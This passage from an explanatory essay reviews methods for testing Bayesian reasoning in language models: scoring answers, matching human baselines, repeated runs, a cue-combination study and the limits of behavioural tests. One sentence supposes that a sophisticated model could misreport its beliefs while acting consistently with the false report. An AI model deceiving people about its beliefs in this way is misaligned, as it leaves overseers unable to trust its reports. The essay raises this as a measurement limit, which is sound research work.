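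If a model's stated probability includes everything that influenced its decision, also knowing the decision shouldn't help predict who is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of illness and diagnoses 50 of them as ill. If 20 of those 50 are ill but only 10 of the others are, the decisions reflect information that the 30% leaves out. In the actual experiments, adding the decision reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. The regret decomposition by Sun and colleagues complements this test by measuring the losses such mismatches cause.

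Testing a model on the same items without reasoning, with reasoning, and with code access shows whether it lacks a method or only the means to carry it out. A model that fails without reasoning but succeeds with it needed to work through intermediate steps. One that sets up the problem correctly but gets the right number only with code needed help with the calculation. A model that fails in all three settings has probably misread the problem or chosen the wrong method.

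The answer format can cause similar confusion. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites research showing that incidental demands of a task can mask what a model can do. A template with no space for working is one such demand. Multiple-choice options can instead make a model look more able than it is by hinting at the solution, and Avena and colleagues saw scores fall when they replaced multiple-choice questions with open ones. The best format is therefore an open question with room for working, followed by a number in a fixed place.

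Finally, researchers can check for memorised text, as Fascendini and colleagues did, by giving models the opening of each problem and asking them to continue it word for word. Success is strong evidence that the problem was in the model's training data, but failure is weaker evidence that it wasn't, because a model may have memorised the solution but not the exact wording of the question.

### How to score the answers

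The simplest score is the absolute error, the distance in percentage points between the answer and the Bayesian reference. It is easy to understand, but it treats a gap of a given size the same anywhere on the scale. In version 4 above, the repeater's 7.5% is only 7 points too high, but its odds are 36 times too large.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the protein tests is more sensitive to such errors. It is the sum of p × log(p ÷ q) over all hypotheses, where p is the correct probability and q is the respondent's. On the original mammogram problem, where p is 7.5% for cancer, three wrong answers score as follows with natural logarithms:

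| Answer | Absolute error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 6.5 points | 0.02 |
| 1% | 6.5 points | 0.09 |
| 0%, counted as 0.0001% | 7.5 points | 0.77 |

The absolute errors are nearly the same, but the divergence is far greater for the answer that rules cancer out. A probability of exactly zero would make the divergence infinite, so Filbry and colleagues raised every probability to at least one in a million. With a minimum of 0.1%, the last divergence would be 0.25 instead of 0.77.

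The order of the two distributions also affects the score. If p and q were swapped, the answer of 0% would score only 0.08. Filbry and colleagues chose the version that penalizes zeros because they consider it worse for a scientist to discard a hypothesis too early than to keep one too long.

Averaging a model's answers can hide the fact that each one is all-or-nothing. Suppose the correct posterior is 75%, and a model answers 100% in three quarters of its sessions and 0% in the rest. Its average answer is exactly right, but every individual answer is off by at least 25 points. The average error would reveal these misses, but it wouldn't show why a model was wrong. On the six mammogram versions, the average error is 42 points for the neglecter, 26 for the repeater and 15 for the formula-filler. The repeater, which ignores the evidence, therefore has a lower average error than the neglecter.

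Overall accuracy can be just as misleading in real results. In the riddle study, the models scored 67.9% and people scored 65.8%, but the models did worse on the altered riddles and people did worse on the real ones. A report should therefore give the error for each version, the two weights from the grid, and the share of answers at exactly 0% or 100%.

### Matching the people to the models

Comparing models with people is informative only if both face the same task, and many reports don't give enough detail to show whether they did. *HumanVQA* (2026) describes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks that test models with images. Only 49 included a human baseline, and just one of those stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, requires reports to state at least how much time people had and what resources they could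 use.

For Bayesian problems, the tools could be matched like this:

| Model's setting | Matching condition for people |
|---|---|
| Answers immediately with a number | Mental arithmetic with a short time limit |
| Reasoning mode | Pen and paper, with plenty of time |
| Reasoning mode and code | Calculator or spreadsheet, with plenty of time |

A model can write thousands of words before a person has started on a problem, so the time each takes can't be compared exactly. Researchers can at least report how many minutes people took alongside the length of the model's reasoning. They should also record whether the people have learned Bayes' rule.

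People and models should get the same instructions, including any template for the answer. In the doctor and nurse study, people answered with sliders and text boxes, which Vitali and Banaji had to replace with a written format for the models. The change was reasonable, but people could do sums on paper before moving a slider, while the models had to fill in the template directly.

Incentives are the hardest condition to match. A researcher can pay people for accuracy, but no one knows what the equivalent is for a model. One option is to tell both groups how their answers will be scored and check whether this changes the models' answers. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* reports a test of this kind, in which the models were told that squared error would determine the score. The probabilities from GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed no more than they did between repeated runs of the ordinary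 prompt, but those from Llama 4 Scout changed considerably more.

The choice of tasks can also favour either people or models. Using only pen and paper, people solved 80.3% of the original 315 tasks for *Humanity's First Exam*. The final version kept only tasks that at least three of the four people had solved, and the same people's accuracy on those 136 tasks was 90.8%. This selection suits a test of whether models can do what people find easy. But the higher figure isn't a fair estimate of human ability, because the human answers helped to select the tasks. A new group of people should provide the baseline.

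### What repeated answers can tell us

Asking one model the same question many times measures how much its answer varies, but does not add participants. Suppose a model always solves 12 of 20 problems and always fails the other 8. With 50 runs per problem, it gets 600 of 1,000 answers right. If a researcher treats these as 1,000 independent answers, the margin of error on the 60% score is about 3 percentage points. If the aim is to predict how the model will do on new problems of the same kind, the margin is about 21 points, because the sample is only 20 problems. Reducing that margin would take more problems rather than more runs.

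Lin recommends basing the sample size on the number of independent units, which in a comparison between models is the number of models. Otherwise the usual formulas can go badly wrong, because models' low variability makes a tiny sample look sufficient. The same applies to generated worlds. Filbry and colleagues ran 40 protein tests but used only five worlds, each eight times with a different protein as the answer.

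Wording is another source of variation that repeated runs don't capture. A test needs several phrasings of each problem, and a conclusion that holds for only one phrasing shouldn't be generalized to others. Lin also warns that some software saves a model's reply and returns it when the same request arrives again. In that case, identical replies would not be evidence that the model is consistent. Companies update models without notice, so a report should record the exact version and the dates of the test.

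### A case where accuracy and strategy came apart

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, studied both how accurate models are and how they combine uncertain information. Their benchmark, BayesBench, borrows from psychophysics, the study of how physical quantities relate to people's judgments of them. It is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name by Samanta and colleagues.

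Nine models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two lines' lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a path through a maze, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. The first three tasks came as text, an image or both. The models had their earlier trials in context and had to answer with only a number. Reasoning was off in every model except GPT-5 Mini, which ran at its lowest reasoning setting because its reasoning could not be switched off completely.

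When someone has two noisy estimates of the same quantity, the Bayesian method is to give more weight to the more reliable one. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the right weights are

weight on text = (1 ÷ σ²_text) ÷ (1 ÷ σ²_text + 1 ÷ σ²_image)

where σ is the typical size of the error from each source. In the maze task, GPT-5 Mini's error was 0.01 with text alone and 0.2 with the image alone, on a scale where 1 is the error from always guessing the middle of the range. Using these figures for σ, the image should get a weight of only about 0.25%. But when GPT-5 Mini had both sources, the image still pulled its answers away from the nearly perfect text estimate. Its accuracy from text gave no warning that it would handle a poor second source badly.

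Ma and colleagues also tested whether models relied more on past trials when they should. A Bayesian who sees a blurred line moves the estimate towards the average of earlier lines. Suppose this average is 0.5 and has a weight of 20%. Then

estimate = 0.8 × observed value + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8 × observed value + 0.1

A respondent who always takes four fifths of what they see and adds 0.1 would give the same answers as the Bayesian in this condition, so no amount of data from it could distinguish the two. If the image becomes blurrier, however, the Bayesian should give more weight to the average, while the other respondent would keep using the same rule.

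The researchers made five changes to each of three tasks, including blurring the images and showing more past trials. They added a point when a model's weight on past experience moved in the direction Bayesian inference requires and subtracted one when it moved the other way. GPT-5 Mini scored 11.9 out of 15, the highest of the nine models. It usually adjusted in the right direction, but it gave the image too much weight in the maze task.

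The score has some weaknesses as a measure of strategy. It ignores the size of each adjustment, and making no adjustment counts as a success. One of the five changes was a prompt that told the model to "behave like a Bayesian observer", so a shift in that condition could just mean the model followed the instruction. The reference for combining sources isn't a true upper limit, since Llama 4 Maverick beat it. The formula gives the best weighted average under its assumptions, but a model may combine text and images in a more complicated way.

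Ma and colleagues warn that benchmarks based only on accuracy may favour models that handle noise poorly. The maze result supports this, but it comes from one task and one model, GPT-5 Mini, at its lowest reasoning setting. They did not test whether more reasoning would have led the model to disregard the image.

### What no behavioural test can show

A test that records only answers can rule out particular explanations, but it can't show that only one process could have produced those answers. For example, a table listing the right answer to every item would get full marks. Generating new items after the model is finished rules out that table, and using a wide grid of items rules out many simple threshold rules, but some other rule will always fit every answer collected so far.

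Tests of stated beliefs have the same limit. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* describes passing its tests as "closer to failing to falsify the belief report than to proving" that the model holds the belief. A sufficiently sophisticated model could also misreport its beliefs and act consistently with the false report.

Failure is also ambiguous. On the test of social blunders that Lin describes, GPT-4 did badly when asked "Did they know?" about the speaker, but well when asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't. It could apparently work out what the speaker knew, but didn't commit to an answer unless it was nearly certain. A model that says "I can't determine the probability" on a Bayesian problem might be failing for a similar reason.

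Experiments on reasoning traces and internal activations can help distinguish explanations that predict the same answers, but they have their own problems and are often impossible to run on commercial models.

### Is correct use of the rule enough?

One could object that these requirements are too strict. A teacher will say, without examining a student's brain, that the student understands Bayes' rule if they can set up and solve unfamiliar Bayesian problems and can tell when the rule doesn't apply. The rule is short and exact, so if a model used it correctly on every new problem, it is hard to say what the model would still fail to understand.

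Fascendini and colleagues cite a possible reply from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, who held that correct output is only the first step in understanding intelligent behaviour because it reveals little about the process behind it. This argument concerns what researchers need to explain a system, and it doesn't show that the system lacks an understanding of probability.

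A better reply is that teachers can rely on long experience of how students generalise. A student who solves ten unfamiliar problems will probably solve the eleventh, even if it resembles a famous puzzle. Models have often failed in that situation. The length of a problem can also affect a model's performance, as it did for the small network that Agarwal and colleagues trained. A good score is therefore weaker evidence that a model will solve new problems than that a student will.

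This reply supports a broader test, but it doesn't show that a model needs anything beyond correct performance. The objection is persuasive if "unfamiliar problems" include ones that look familiar, ones that are longer than usual, ones where Bayes' rule is the wrong tool, and ones that leave out a necessary number. Anyone who still denies that a model understands the rule after it passes all of these should be able to describe another kind of problem they expect it to fail. If they can't, the disagreement is only about how to use the word "understand".
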